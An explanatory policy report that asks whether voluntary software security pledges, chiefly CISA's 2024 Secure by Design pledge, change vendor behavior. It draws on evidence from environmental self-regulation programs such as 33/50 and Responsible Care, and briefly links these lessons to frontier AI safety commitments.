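# Do voluntary software security pledges change vendor behavior, and what follows for frontier AI?

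## What is a software security pledge, and why would vendors need one?

A software security pledge is a public promise by a software company to make its products safer, with no legal penalty of its own if the company breaks it. In the best-known example, 68 software makers joined the Secure by Design pledge of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency for civilian cyber defense, in May 2024. They promised to work toward seven goals for a year, and CISA let them decide how to meet each one. Governments have sought similar promises from the developers of advanced AI. It is hard to tell whether such promises change anything, partly because many signers are security companies that might have done the work anyway.

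### From flaw to fix

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. The formal definition in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) also includes the consequence, a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, which means that someone reads data they shouldn't, alters it, or knocks the system out of service. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. For much business software, the customer has to install the patch.

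The US company Progress Software sells MOVEit Transfer, a program for organizations that exchange large files. The program had an SQL injection vulnerability, which is an old and simple kind of flaw. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. When a visitor types a name into a web form, the program builds a command around it, such as "find the files that belong to Smith". If the program pastes the visitor's text straight into the command, a visitor can type SQL instead of a name and turn the command into "list every file". The standard remedy is a parameterized query, in which the program sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as an instruction.

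Attackers found the MOVEit flaw before its vendor, Progress Software, did. Rapid7 (2023) traced data theft back to at least May 27 and 28, 2023. BTW Media's *MOVEit and the file transfer trust boundary*, summarizing a Progress filing, reports that a customer called the company on the evening of May 28 about unusual activity and that its investigators identified the flaw on May 30. Progress published an advisory and a patch on May 31, and CISA issued its own warning the next day. A code review with the security firm Huntress then found more flaws, and Progress told customers to install another patch, released on June 9.

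A customer who patched within an hour of the first advisory could still have been days too late to stop the first thefts. The best protection against those thefts was safer code from the start, which only the vendor could supply.

On June 2 the flaw received a public number, CVE-2023-34362. Each CVE number has a public record that describes one known vulnerability. Many vendors write the records for their own products. The CVE Program's rules give the first chance to assign a number to the organization most directly responsible for the product, often its vendor. If the flaw is already public and the vendor declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, the program can let someone else assign the number. The rules recommend, but do not require, that vendors disclose flaws that could cause significant harm. A vendor with few CVE records may therefore have safe products, or it may just report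 few of its flaws.

A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a standard label for the type of coding error behind a vulnerability, whereas a CVE record describes one specific vulnerability. SQL injection, for example, is CWE-89. In *New to CWE*, MITRE, the nonprofit that maintains the list, works through the example of CWE-798, a password written into a product's source code, where the customer's administrators cannot change it.

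Multi-factor authentication guards against a different failure, the stolen or guessed password, by requiring at least two kinds of proof at login. NIST's *multi-factor authentication* glossary entry lists three kinds: something you know (a password), something you have (a phone or hardware key) and something you are (a fingerprint). Its use seems to depend heavily on the vendor. In *Unsafe at Any CPU Speed*, a February 2023 speech, CISA's then director Jen Easterly cited company figures of 95% of users for Apple's iCloud, about a quarter of Microsoft's enterprise customers and under 3% of Twitter users. She attributed Apple's figure to its decision to make multi-factor authentication the default. The three services have very different users, so the default can't explain the whole gap, but the vendor controls that setting.

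### Why insecure software sells

Vendors have long known about flaws like the one in MOVEit, so ignorance is a poor explanation for why they persist. The FBI and CISA noted in CISA's *Secure by Design Alert* on SQL injection that such flaws had been documented for two decades and that effective remedies existed. Easterly noted in *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem* that ten of the 13 "unforgivable" software defects MITRE listed in 2007 were still on its list of the most dangerous weaknesses in 2024.

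The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson offered another explanation in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), arguing that insecurity owes at least as much to bad incentives as to bad engineering. Part of his case rests on the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". *The Economics of Information Security*, a 2006 review by Anderson and Moore, illustrates the idea with a town that has 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000. Sellers know which is which and buyers don't. Buyers should therefore offer the average, $1,500, but no owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars remain on offer and the price falls toward $1,000. Software buyers likewise can't see how carefully a vendor wrote its code, so they have no reason to pay extra for care, and the vendor has little reason to invest in it. The problem may be even worse for software,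 because the vendor often doesn't know how secure its product is either.

A pledge of better security is another claim that buyers can't verify, unless it comes with evidence that a careless vendor would struggle to produce.

Losses also fall on people other than the vendor. The MOVEit attackers may have made as much as $100 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and FBI Urge Renewed Effort to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws*. They took data from thousands of organizations, and much of it concerned people who had never bought MOVEit and had no say in who did. Economists call such losses externalities. Anderson cites an example from the economist Hal Varian, in which a computer owner might gladly pay $100 for software that protects their own machine, but hardly $1 to stop criminals from using that machine to attack Amazon.

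Bank fraud illustrates how security can be affected by who bears the loss. In the United States, a bank had to refund a disputed cash-machine withdrawal unless it could show that the customer was wrong. British banks could generally insist that their systems were secure and leave the customer with the loss. Anderson and Moore reported that British banks spent more on security yet suffered more fraud, because staff who could dismiss complaints grew careless. The two countries' banking systems differ in many ways, so this comparison is not a controlled test, but it suggests that a company's security spending is a poor guide to how well it protects people.

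Vendors also gain by shipping early. A program becomes more valuable as more people use it, and customers find it hard to switch once they have settled in, so the first vendor to build a large customer base may keep it. Anderson thought the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in such markets. Strict security can even hurt a young platform by making work harder for the outside developers whose applications attract customers.

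*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) turned the point about speed into a formal model. Its key assumption is that writing a patch costs the same however many customers receive it. A $1 million patch would cost $1,000 per customer for a vendor with 1,000 customers, but only $1 per customer for a vendor with a million, because copies cost next to nothing. A carmaker that finds a defect, by contrast, has to repair every car. The software vendor therefore gains by releasing a buggier product early and fixing it once the market has grown. The more it invests in its ability to patch, the earlier it can enter the market.

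In the 2006 journal version of *Sell First, Fix Later*, a monopolist releases its product later and with *fewer* bugs than would be socially optimal, because customers lose the use of the product while they wait. The model therefore doesn't show that early, buggy release is always bad for society, though people often cite it that way. When Arora and colleagues added a competitor, the firm with the more valuable product entered earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first and better support afterward. Customers may accept this trade-off. The case for intervention is stronger when the harm falls on people who had no part in the trade-off, such as those whose records were stored on a MOVEit server.

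Incentives are only part of the reason vendors ship insecure software. In an April 2023 post, CISA staff also blamed complexity, unvetted third-party components and the need to keep old systems working, though they saw economic incentives as a factor in all of these. Some vendors also improved their security without a pledge. In a 2023 speech, more than a year before the CISA pledge existed, Easterly cited the example of Google. It had written most of the new code in Android 13 in languages that prevent a large class of memory errors, and had found no such errors in the part written in one of them, Rust.

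A vendor might still want a pledge because, if rivals sign too, it is at less of a disadvantage when it spends time on security that customers can't see. It might also have a less flattering motive. Anderson and Moore observed that companies had set up certification schemes for software and websites partly to reassure a wary public and partly to forestall costlier government regulation.

### Five instruments, in order of force

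Governments and buyers have other ways to change a vendor's incentives. The table lists five, roughly from weakest to strongest legal force.

| Instrument | Who acts | Who checks | What failure costs the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | The vendor makes a public promise | Mostly the vendor, through its own reports; outsiders if they take an interest | Embarrassment, perhaps some lost sales |
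| Disclosure norm | Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately and sets a date for publication | The finder | Publication of an unfixed flaw, which also exposes customers |
| Purchasing condition | A buyer, often a government, puts security terms in its contracts | The buyer, who may rely on the vendor's signed statement (an attestation) | The contract, and possibly legal action over a false statement |
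| Product law | A legislature sets requirements for everything on the market | A regulator or an outside assessor, sometimes after the vendor's own declaration | Fines, or removal from sale |
| Liability | An injured party sues after the harm | A court | Damages and legal costs |

A measure's practical effect does not always match its legal force. A disclosure norm needs no statute, but it affects even vendors that have promised nothing, because whoever finds a flaw can publish it without their consent. An attestation that nobody reads is, in practice, closer to a pledge. A purchasing condition binds only the companies that want the contract, but it can include a real inspection. In 2019 the file-storage company Dropbox rewrote its supplier contracts to require multi-factor authentication and to let Dropbox test suppliers' systems, and Easterly cited this as an example for others to follow.

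Liability comes last in the table because a court can compel evidence and set damages to match the harm. But software vendors have long disclaimed liability in their contracts, which can make it weaker in practice than a purchasing condition. Easterly proposed legislation that would stop them from doing so and would give companies that develop their products securely a "safe harbor", or legal shield. *Upgraded Software and Embedded Improvements* (2024) describes two narrower proposals, one to make vendors pay what it costs their users to install patches, and another to turn the norm of publicly disclosing vulnerabilities into a law.

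### Where secure by design came from

Secure by design is the principle that software makers, rather than their customers, should remove security flaws and set safe defaults before sale. The idea is decades old, as CISA's staff admitted. It became a government campaign on April 13, 2023, when CISA published the paper *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* jointly with the National Security Agency, the FBI and seven agencies from Australia, Canada, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand.

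The agencies objected to an arrangement in which vendors fix flaws after sale and customers apply the patches at their own expense. They wanted vendors to take responsibility for what happens to their customers, publish far more about their failures, and put senior executives in charge of security. Many products come with a "hardening guide", a list of settings that the customer must change to make the product safe. The agencies proposed that products instead arrive locked down, with a "loosening guide" that explains the risk of each setting the customer might relax. They conceded that these changes could raise development costs but predicted that vendors would save on maintenance later. The paper had no legal force, and its disclaimer states that it "does not automatically serve as a regulatory document".

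The paper says in one sentence that security features should come with the base product, as seatbelts come with every new car. Easterly expanded on the comparison in her speeches and articles, arguing that Americans blamed road deaths on bad drivers for the first half of the twentieth century, much as people now blame a hacked company for failing to install a patch. Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* shifted attention to the design of the cars, and manufacturers eventually made seatbelts, airbags and anti-lock brakes standard.

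The history of car safety is an awkward argument for voluntary promises. Congress passed a federal vehicle safety law in 1966, the year after Nader's book, and TechTarget (2023), reporting on a CISA conference talk about the same analogy, credited the book with the creation of the US Department of Transportation. Easterly said that regulation had played a significant role in making cars safer, but that it was no panacea, and she called government purchasing one of the most effective tools. The history supports the claim that manufacturers can build safer products, but it gives much less support to the idea that they will do so because someone asks, which is the approach CISA took when it launched its pledge in 2024.

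### The same kind of promise in frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have made similar promises. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, gave the White House voluntary commitments that included internal and external security testing before release. In May 2024, the same month as the CISA pledge, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising to publish safety frameworks. These are policies covering which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The incentives look similar to those in software, since customers can't inspect a model's safety, a serious failure could hurt people who never used it, and companies race to release first. Software has the longer record because governments, buyers and researchers have had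 decades to try stronger measures than pledges.

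## How can we tell whether a pledge changed anything?

Suppose a software maker signs a pledge in May to turn on multi-factor authentication for all its customers. In November it publishes a post about its progress, and the following March it changes the default setting. But if its engineers had scheduled that change before anyone proposed a pledge, the pledge made no difference. Evaluators use the term *counterfactual* for what the company would have done without the pledge. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so any claim that a pledge worked depends on an estimate of it.

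A company can also sign and report without doing much. The best-studied voluntary program is Responsible Care, which the US chemical industry's trade association created in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox explained in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that members promised ongoing cuts in waste but chose their own targets. In principle, a company could meet that requirement by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year and submitted the results, signed by the chief executive.

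Even real improvement among a program's members doesn't show that the program caused it. In *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026), the American Chemistry Council, a trade association, reports a 24% drop since 2017 in members' "Tier 1" process safety events, the most serious class. If other chemical companies improved as much, the program may have added nothing.

### Selection, shared trends and bad measures

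The cleanest test of a pledge would be to choose by lottery which companies could sign it. Governments don't do this because they want as many signatures as they can get. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (2006) noted in *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US* how hard evaluation is without random assignment.

Without random assignment, companies choose whether to sign. A vendor that is already improving can promise further improvement with little extra effort, so signers may do better than non-signers for reasons that predate the pledge. Signers may also do worse, because a company with a poor record may sign to deflect criticism. King and Lenox found that chemical companies with high emissions for their size and sector were more likely to belong to Responsible Care.

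Better programming tools, a wave of attacks or a new law may also improve security across the industry, among signers and non-signers alike. If we only compared signers before and after the pledge, we would attribute all of that improvement to the pledge.

A vendor's CVE count can be a misleading measure of its security. A code review like the one that followed the MOVEit thefts can raise the count while making the product safer. The count may also rise because a vendor starts publishing records for flaws it used to fix quietly. Pollution data have a similar weakness. The US government's audit office, the GAO, warned in *Toxic Substances* (1994) that companies changed their methods of estimating waste from year to year, so a reported cut might not be a real one.

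### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a pledge led vendors to put CWE labels, which name the type of coding error, on more of their CVE records. The figures here are invented. In the year after the pledge, the share of records with a label rises from 60% to 80% among signers and from 50% to 65% among non-signers.

The apparent gain is 20 points. But non-signers gained 15 points without signing anything, and signers might have done the same. Subtracting one gain from the other leaves 5 points, which is the *difference in differences*:

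(80 − 60) − (65 − 50) = 20 − 15 = 5

This method accounts for the signers' higher starting point and for any trend that affects both groups equally. It assumes that the two groups would have gained the same number of points without the pledge.

Earlier data can cast doubt on that assumption. Suppose that in the year before the pledge, signers went from 45% to 60% and non-signers from 40% to 50%. Signers were already gaining 5 points a year more than non-signers. If that difference had continued without the pledge, signers would have gained 20 points in the pledge year: the 15 that non-signers gained, plus 5. Signers did gain 20 points, so the estimated effect of the pledge falls from 5 points to zero.

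The true effect could also be larger than 5 points. If publicity about the pledge led some non-signers to add labels, their 15-point rise includes part of the pledge's effect, which the subtraction removes. The apparent effect also depends on the scale used. Signers cut the share of records *without* a label from 40% to 20%, a fall of half, while non-signers cut theirs from 50% to 35%, a fall of less than a third. An evaluator who picks the scale after seeing the results can make the pledge look better or worse.

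A label only describes a flaw, so the pledge could have caused all 20 points without making any product safer.

### 33/50: a target met early

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. The program was called 33/50 after its national goals of a 33% cut by 1992 and a 50% cut by 1995, both from 1988 levels. Companies set their own targets and faced no penalty for missing them or dropping out. Unlike most software pledges, the program came with good data on companies that stayed out, because a federal law already required large facilities to report their toxic releases every year.

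The 33/50 program succeeded by its own goals. EPA (1999) reported in its final record that releases had fallen by half in 1994, a year early. Nearly 1,300 companies had joined, and of the 779 whose pledges EPA could measure against 1988 levels, 593 had met or exceeded them.

However, the 1988 baseline made the program look better because it included cuts made before the launch. GAO calculated that about 40% of the reductions up to 1992 came before the program began, and about 26% came from companies that never joined. EPA's final figures also show that participants were ahead from the start.

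| Change in releases of the 17 chemicals | 1988–1990, before the program | 1990–1995, during it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | −20.5% | −54.6% |
| Non-participants | −7.1% | −35.8% |

The two periods differ in length, so yearly rates make a fairer comparison. Participants' releases fell by about 11% a year before the program and 15% a year during it. For non-participants, the rates were about 4% and 8.5%. Both groups' reductions sped up, and the participants' lead shrank slightly, from about 7 points a year to about 6. This rough calculation shows no benefit from the program. Two years is a short period for judging the earlier trend, but the large gap in the right-hand column is clearly not, on its own, evidence of an effect.

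Comparing the targeted chemicals with others gives more favorable evidence for the program. Before the launch, releases of the 17 targeted chemicals fell by 15.4% and those of other reported chemicals by 14.3%. During the program, releases of the targeted chemicals fell by 46.9% and those of the others by 25.3%. We would expect this pattern from an effective program, because the two groups had similar trends until the launch and the targeted chemicals then fell more.

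Other rules could produce the same pattern. Two of the 17 chemicals deplete the ozone layer, and the United States was phasing them out under an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol. EPA's figures for each chemical imply that the fall during the program was still about 40% without those two. But GAO noted that EPA had chosen chemicals that the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act were due to regulate, and companies that cut early could get more time to comply with the new standards. Some of these companies were probably preparing for the law.

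Academic studies of 33/50 disagree. An early one found significant reductions, but according to Innes and Sam (2008), later researchers argued that the effect vanished once they accounted for changes over time. In *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, Vidovic and Khanna (2011) studied 2,034 facilities whose 197 parent companies had all joined, comparing facilities that had made their own commitment with those that had not. Releases fell, but they detected no link between a facility's participation and the decline.

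Bi and Khanna's *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (2012) found the opposite, that participating facilities cut their releases significantly faster. The choice of comparison group may explain part of the disagreement. Vidovic and Khanna noted that Bi and Khanna's earlier work on the program also included facilities whose parent companies had never joined. Including those facilities can reveal a change that a parent company made at all its plants, which Vidovic and Khanna's design would miss, but it also raises the risk of mistaking a difference between companies for an effect of the program.

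### Responsible Care: more pollution, fewer accidents

King and Lenox had emissions data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 chemical companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol, and compared each facility with others of its size in the same line of business.

They found no sign that Responsible Care had sped up its members' improvement. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. In most of their models, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap in relative performance was no longer statistically significant when they allowed for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about saying that the program did harm. They also suggested that the program might have helped non-members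 improve by drawing public attention to them. They acknowledged that members might have reported their emissions more accurately, which would have made their relative performance look worse than it was.

Self-selection remained a problem. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed it with instrumental variables, which are factors that make a company more likely to join but don't otherwise affect pollution at the plant under study. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might push Dow into the program, but it shouldn't directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. The method fails if Dow applies what it learns in New Jersey to Louisiana, and the authors ran statistical checks for that kind of problem.

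They estimated that, across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, membership *raised* a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. The earlier draft, which covered fewer plants and measured pollution relative to plant size, found no average effect in most versions of the analysis and an increase of 7–9% in some. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but none of these average estimates shows a reduction.

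The same two economists found the reverse for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66, which would still save $180 million a year.

One possible explanation is that an accident wrecks the company's own equipment and halts its production, while routine pollution mostly harms other people. A program without penalties may work better where companies already have their own reasons to improve. If so, a software pledge should do least to prevent losses to outsiders, such as the people whose records the MOVEit attackers took.

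### Do sanctions and outside checks help?

When King and Lenox wrote, the trade association had never expelled a member for breaking the Responsible Care rules. A board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox contrasted the association with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which US nuclear operators set up to police themselves and which an earlier study had judged highly successful. The institute twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, and one of those cases ended in a shutdown order. King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". The nuclear industry also had far fewer companies and less competition, so penalties may not fully explain the institute's success.

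The chemical industry later added outside audits. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, an essay for his business school, Tuck, King listed a way to sanction violators as the first condition of an effective program and impartial checking as the second. He also thought Responsible Care had improved since its reforms. But the main article he cited appeared in 2005, the year certification by independent auditors became mandatory, so it offers little evidence about what the audits achieved.

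Later studies did not find that the audits helped. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, compared members with non-members before and after the change, and found no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used the same approach for accidents at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect.

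Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in a draft of the emissions paper, gave some possible reasons. The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but did not hold it to any level of emissions. By 2002, laws and regulations covered 75% of the program's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, so the program had less to add. Neither reason is conclusive, because auditors for ISO 14001, an international environmental standard, also check management systems, and the draft cites two careful studies in which plants certified under that standard cut pollution more than others did.

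Outside checks don't guarantee better results. An auditor of a software pledge who confirms that a vendor has a security process may have less effect than one who tests whether the product still contains SQL injection flaws.

### Four ways a pledge could work

A pledge might change a vendor's behavior in several ways, and each should leave different traces.

| Way a pledge could work | What would happen | Observation that would support it |
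|---|---|---|
| Public commitment | Managers want to avoid the embarrassment of a broken promise, and security staff cite the promise when they ask for money | After signing, vendors improve more on what they promised than on similar things they left out |
| Peer learning | Signers show each other what works | Weaker vendors adopt specific practices after contact with signers that already use them, even where no customer would notice |
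| Buyer pressure | Customers favor signers, or ask them for proof | Signers whose customers ask about the pledge improve more than signers whose customers don't |
| Fear of regulation | Vendors act to head off a law or prepare for one | Effort rises when a law looks likely, drops when the threat recedes, and is greatest among the vendors that the law would affect most |

Public commitment could explain the faster fall in the 17 targeted chemicals, but so could fear of regulation, since new rules were coming for the same chemicals. An evaluator could separate the two explanations only if the pledge included some items that no law was about to cover.

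There is some evidence for peer learning. *Inducing Pollution Prevention Adoption* found that participants in 33/50 were 38% more likely than non-participants to adopt pollution-prevention practices, even after adjusting for self-selection. That result would also fit the other three explanations, and it doesn't show that participants learned the practices from each other. King and Lenox cited a study of 16 facilities in which Responsible Care had the most influence on companies that already had an environmental program. Information also flowed more easily among the advanced companies, so learning of this kind would help them more than the laggards.

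Outside information can put pressure on companies even when they have made no promise. Companies cut toxic emissions more when more of their peers had ratings from an independent firm, according to The Society Pages' summary of research by Sharkey and Bromley on thousands of public companies. The size of the effect depended on competition and regulatory oversight. Software buyers might respond similarly to comparable security ratings, whether or not the vendors had signed a pledge.

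The case for fear of regulation is stronger on why companies join than on what they do afterward. Vidovic and Khanna cited two studies in which plants with more inspections or penalties under the Clean Air Act were likelier to join 33/50. On results, Coglianese and Nash (2016), in *Motivating Without Mandates*, a review of research on voluntary environmental programs, concluded that the most effective ones seem to depend on community pressure and the threat of regulation. Even the studies that detected an effect generally found a small one. Yet governments tend to use voluntary programs where that threat is weak. Most cover pollutants that no law yet regulates and for which legal authority may be hard to obtain, according to Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work**?*

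## What did the CISA pledge ask, and how many signers reported back?

CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* covered enterprise software, which organizations run on their own computers or use as online services. It left out consumer products and physical devices, though their makers could report on them too. Signers promised "a good-faith effort to work towards" seven goals over the following year. The pledge was "voluntary and not legally binding", and signers had "the discretion to decide how best they can meet and demonstrate" each goal. They could start with some of their products and publish a plan for the rest.

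Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA's original version of the pledge contained stronger commitments, but industry executives pushed back because companies worried that the agency was in effect trying to regulate software security. Jack Cable, a CISA adviser who helped lead the program, acknowledged the compromise in an October 2024 interview with The Record, *CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*. He said the pledge could succeed only if CISA thought it ambitious enough and companies "felt comfortable committing to" it.

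### Two checkable goals and five open ones

A promise is checkable if an outsider can tell, without the vendor's help, whether the vendor has kept it. One of the pledge's seven goals is checkable, and another is partly checkable. The other five commit the vendor only to making some progress.

| Goal | What the signer worked toward | Can an outsider check it? | Evidence CISA would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
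| Multi-factor authentication | More use of it among customers | No, the goal is open | Usage statistics, or a post about a new default setting |
| Default passwords | Fewer products that share one preset password | No, the goal is open | A post on how the vendor is phasing them out |
| Classes of vulnerability | Fewer flaws of one or more types, which the vendor picks | No, the goal is open | A plan for moving to safer programming languages |
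| Security patches | More customers installing them | No, the goal is open | The share of customers on each version |
| Vulnerability disclosure policy | A published policy with four set elements | Yes | The policy |
| CVE records | Complete records, published promptly for serious flaws | Partly | The records, or the vendor's policy on when it issues them |
| Evidence of intrusions | Better means for customers to detect a break-in | No, the goal is open | A plan for adding activity logs |

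The disclosure policy is the clearest duty, since anyone can read the policy and check it for four required elements. Within a year of signing, the signer had to publish a policy that lets the public test its products, promises not to pursue legal action against people who follow the policy in good faith, gives them a clear way to report flaws, and allows them to publish what they find under the usual rules of coordinated disclosure, after a fix or an agreed time.

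The CVE goal asked signers to do two things. The first was to include an accurate CWE label in every CVE record for their products, along with a CPE entry, a standard product name that lets customers match the record to what they run. Anyone can download the records and count the missing entries, but judging whether a label is right takes more work. The second was to publish timely records for at least the critical and high-impact flaws that customers have to patch or that attackers are already using, including flaws the vendor's own staff discovered. This is much harder to check, because only the vendor knows how many flaws its staff discovered and CISA didn't define "timely" as a number of days.

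CISA seems to have recognized that these two goals were different. It suggested ways to achieve each of the other five but not these two, citing their "specific nature". Cable made a similar distinction when explaining what the agency could track. CISA could collect data on CVE records and disclosure policies, but it had no single source of data on default passwords or whole classes of vulnerability, so for those it relied on what companies published.

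The default password goal doesn't specify how much progress is enough, so a vendor with a hundred products can make progress by removing the shared password from one of them. If CISA had asked for no default passwords in any product shipped after May 2025, a customer with a single new device could have proved that a vendor had broken the pledge. The multi-factor authentication goal is even looser, because CISA's examples of measurable progress include taking part in standards forums and explaining how that work will eventually help.

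This flexibility is defensible because, as Cable pointed out, the signers ranged from makers of traditional installed software to the largest cloud providers, and a goal can mean different things to each. A target for how many customers install patches makes little sense for a cloud company that patches its own servers. Signers also liked the approach. In The Record's *These major software firms took CISA's secure-by-design pledge*, Okta's chief security officer expected the program to succeed partly because its goals were "reachable", and his counterpart at Fortinet thought they were realistic for small firms while leaving large ones room to improve.

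But CISA could have kept the flexibility and still asked each signer to state a numerical target in advance, as many companies did in the EPA's 33/50 program. Without one, a vendor can decide what counts as success after it sees the results.

The pledge has no common scale for measuring progress, so a customer cannot use it to compare a vendor's successive reports, or to compare one vendor with another. At the six-month mark, Sophos's security chief told The Record that the security company had achieved the "core requirements" of all seven goals. In July 2025, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), Sophos reported progress on all seven but said it had not fully realized every goal. Both statements could be true, since Sophos had set itself further tasks beyond the core requirements.

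A signer could also fulfill the pledge without changing anything, because CISA asked vendors that already met a goal only to describe publicly how they did so. Fortinet, for example, had met many of the goals before it signed. A progress report may therefore accurately describe a vendor's security without showing any improvement since it signed.

### From 68 signers to 267

CISA announced the pledge with 68 signers on May 8, 2024. An early version of CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* listed 183, and *CISA's Secure By Design* (Cobb, 2024) counted 199 by September 6. Cobb, who worked for the signer SecurityScorecard, found that total "disheartening" given how many companies make software. By November, six months after the announcement, the pledge had 248 signers.

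Growth then slowed. After 180 companies joined in the first six months, only 19 joined in the next ten, and CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* listed 267 companies in September 2025. The list included Microsoft, Cisco, IBM and Amazon Web Services, but not Oracle, SAP, Adobe or Progress Software, the maker of MOVEit.

Bright Defense, a security consultancy, put the total at 367 in June 2026 and attributed that number to CISA's list. That figure is doubtful, and the September 2025 count of 267 is safer to use. The two differ by exactly 100, so someone may have misread a digit. If 367 is right, 100 companies joined in nine months, about five times as many as in the previous ten months, at a time when the program had lost all three advisers who led it.

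### How many reported?

In late October 2024, Cable estimated there had been "maybe 15 or so reports that are concrete and do show measurable progress". That is about 6% of 248 signers, or less if some companies had published more than one report. But each signer had a year from the day it joined, so even the first group still had until May 2025.

The 68 launch signers' year was over by June 2025. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports*, a web page with links to signers' reports, then listed about ten companies, including Cloudflare, Fortinet, Ivanti and Snowflake. That is just under 4% of the 267 signers counted that September, the closest count available. The comparison is harsh because most of the 267 still had time left in their year. Even if every company listed was a launch signer, no more than about 15% of the launch group had a report on the page.

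CISA's page was also missing some reports. It left out Okta and Sophos, which had both described their progress to The Record. It also left out Tenable and Trend Micro, which Bugcrowd praised for sharing detailed progress, and Vanta, which Bugcrowd praised for its regular updates. Bugcrowd is a signer that runs vulnerability disclosure programs for other companies.

| Known to have reported | Compared with | Share |
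|---|---|---|
| About 15 reports, October 2024 | 248 signers | 6% |
| About 10 companies on CISA's page, June 2025 | 267 signers | Just under 4% |
| The same companies | The 68 launch signers | At most 15% |
| The same companies plus the five that the page missed | 267 signers | Under 6% |

The true number is probably higher than any of these, because a full count would require searching all 267 companies' websites. According to Cable, CISA was asking signers to send in their posts, so a vendor that published a report without telling the agency could easily have gone unlisted. Bright Defense described the page as still in use in June 2026 but didn't give a number of companies.

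In another way, the page overstates how much signers reported. Amazon Web Services was listed for a post about one new login method, and Ivanti for its disclosure policy and its new ability to assign its own CVE numbers. These entries are relevant to the pledge, but each covers only one or two of the seven goals. A count of companies that had reported on all seven would be smaller.

Bugcrowd had the impression that many signers had yet to share any tangible progress six months in, and it warned that the pledge could become a "checkbox exercise". Bugcrowd sells services that help vendors meet the disclosure goal, so it had a commercial interest in signers doing more, but its view fits the numbers.

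### Silence as the only penalty

CISA did not plan to remove companies that failed to deliver. Cable's reason was that the public should be able to see who had followed through, and removing a company from the list would hide its failure. CISA planned to link to every report on one page. If a signer had published nothing after a year, he said, "that will be evident by the lack of updates". CISA built the page and was advertising it on its home page by November 2024.

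This could work only if a missing entry reliably meant that a company had failed to report, and the cases of Okta and Sophos show that it didn't. CISA's list of signers also gave no joining dates, so readers couldn't tell whether a company with no entry had reached the end of its year. Bright Defense advised software buyers to start by asking a vendor when it had signed.

The wording of the pledge made silence even harder to interpret. A signer that made measurable progress "should publicly document" it within the year, while one that made none was only "encouraged" to tell CISA what it had tried and what had got in the way, and to publish its approach so that others could learn. A company could therefore try, achieve nothing measurable and stay silent without breaking the pledge, and outsiders couldn't distinguish it from one that never tried. In his interview, Cable described a stricter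 promise than the one companies signed, saying they had committed to showing the public measurable progress within a year.

CISA had two further checks in mind. One was an assessment by a civil-society organization. Cable said the main reason was independence rather than a shortage of staff, since CISA didn't want to be "both the convener and the arbiter" of the pledge. The other was a set of public reports by CISA, combining its data on CVE records and disclosure policies with lessons from the companies' own accounts.

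Bugcrowd urged CISA to publish periodic updates and an annual report. Neither seems to have appeared. In January 2026, CISA's pledge page linked to the list of signers, the companies' reports and their statements of support, but not to an outside assessment or a report by the agency. When more than 250 companies had signed, Easterly wrote that "more and more companies" were reporting good progress, but she didn't say how many.

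CISA's data on CVE records would have been the easiest part to release, because the records are public. In September 2026 the agency published a white paper, separate from the pledge, on the quality of CVE data across the industry. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that experts were skeptical, partly because CISA had not released its baseline metrics. Anyone evaluating the pledge would need similar metrics.

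CISA states in its disclaimer that it "does not enforce nor verify adherence to the pledge". It adds that a listing on its progress page doesn't mean that CISA vouches for a product's security or that the company has met the minimum security standards in any federal contract.

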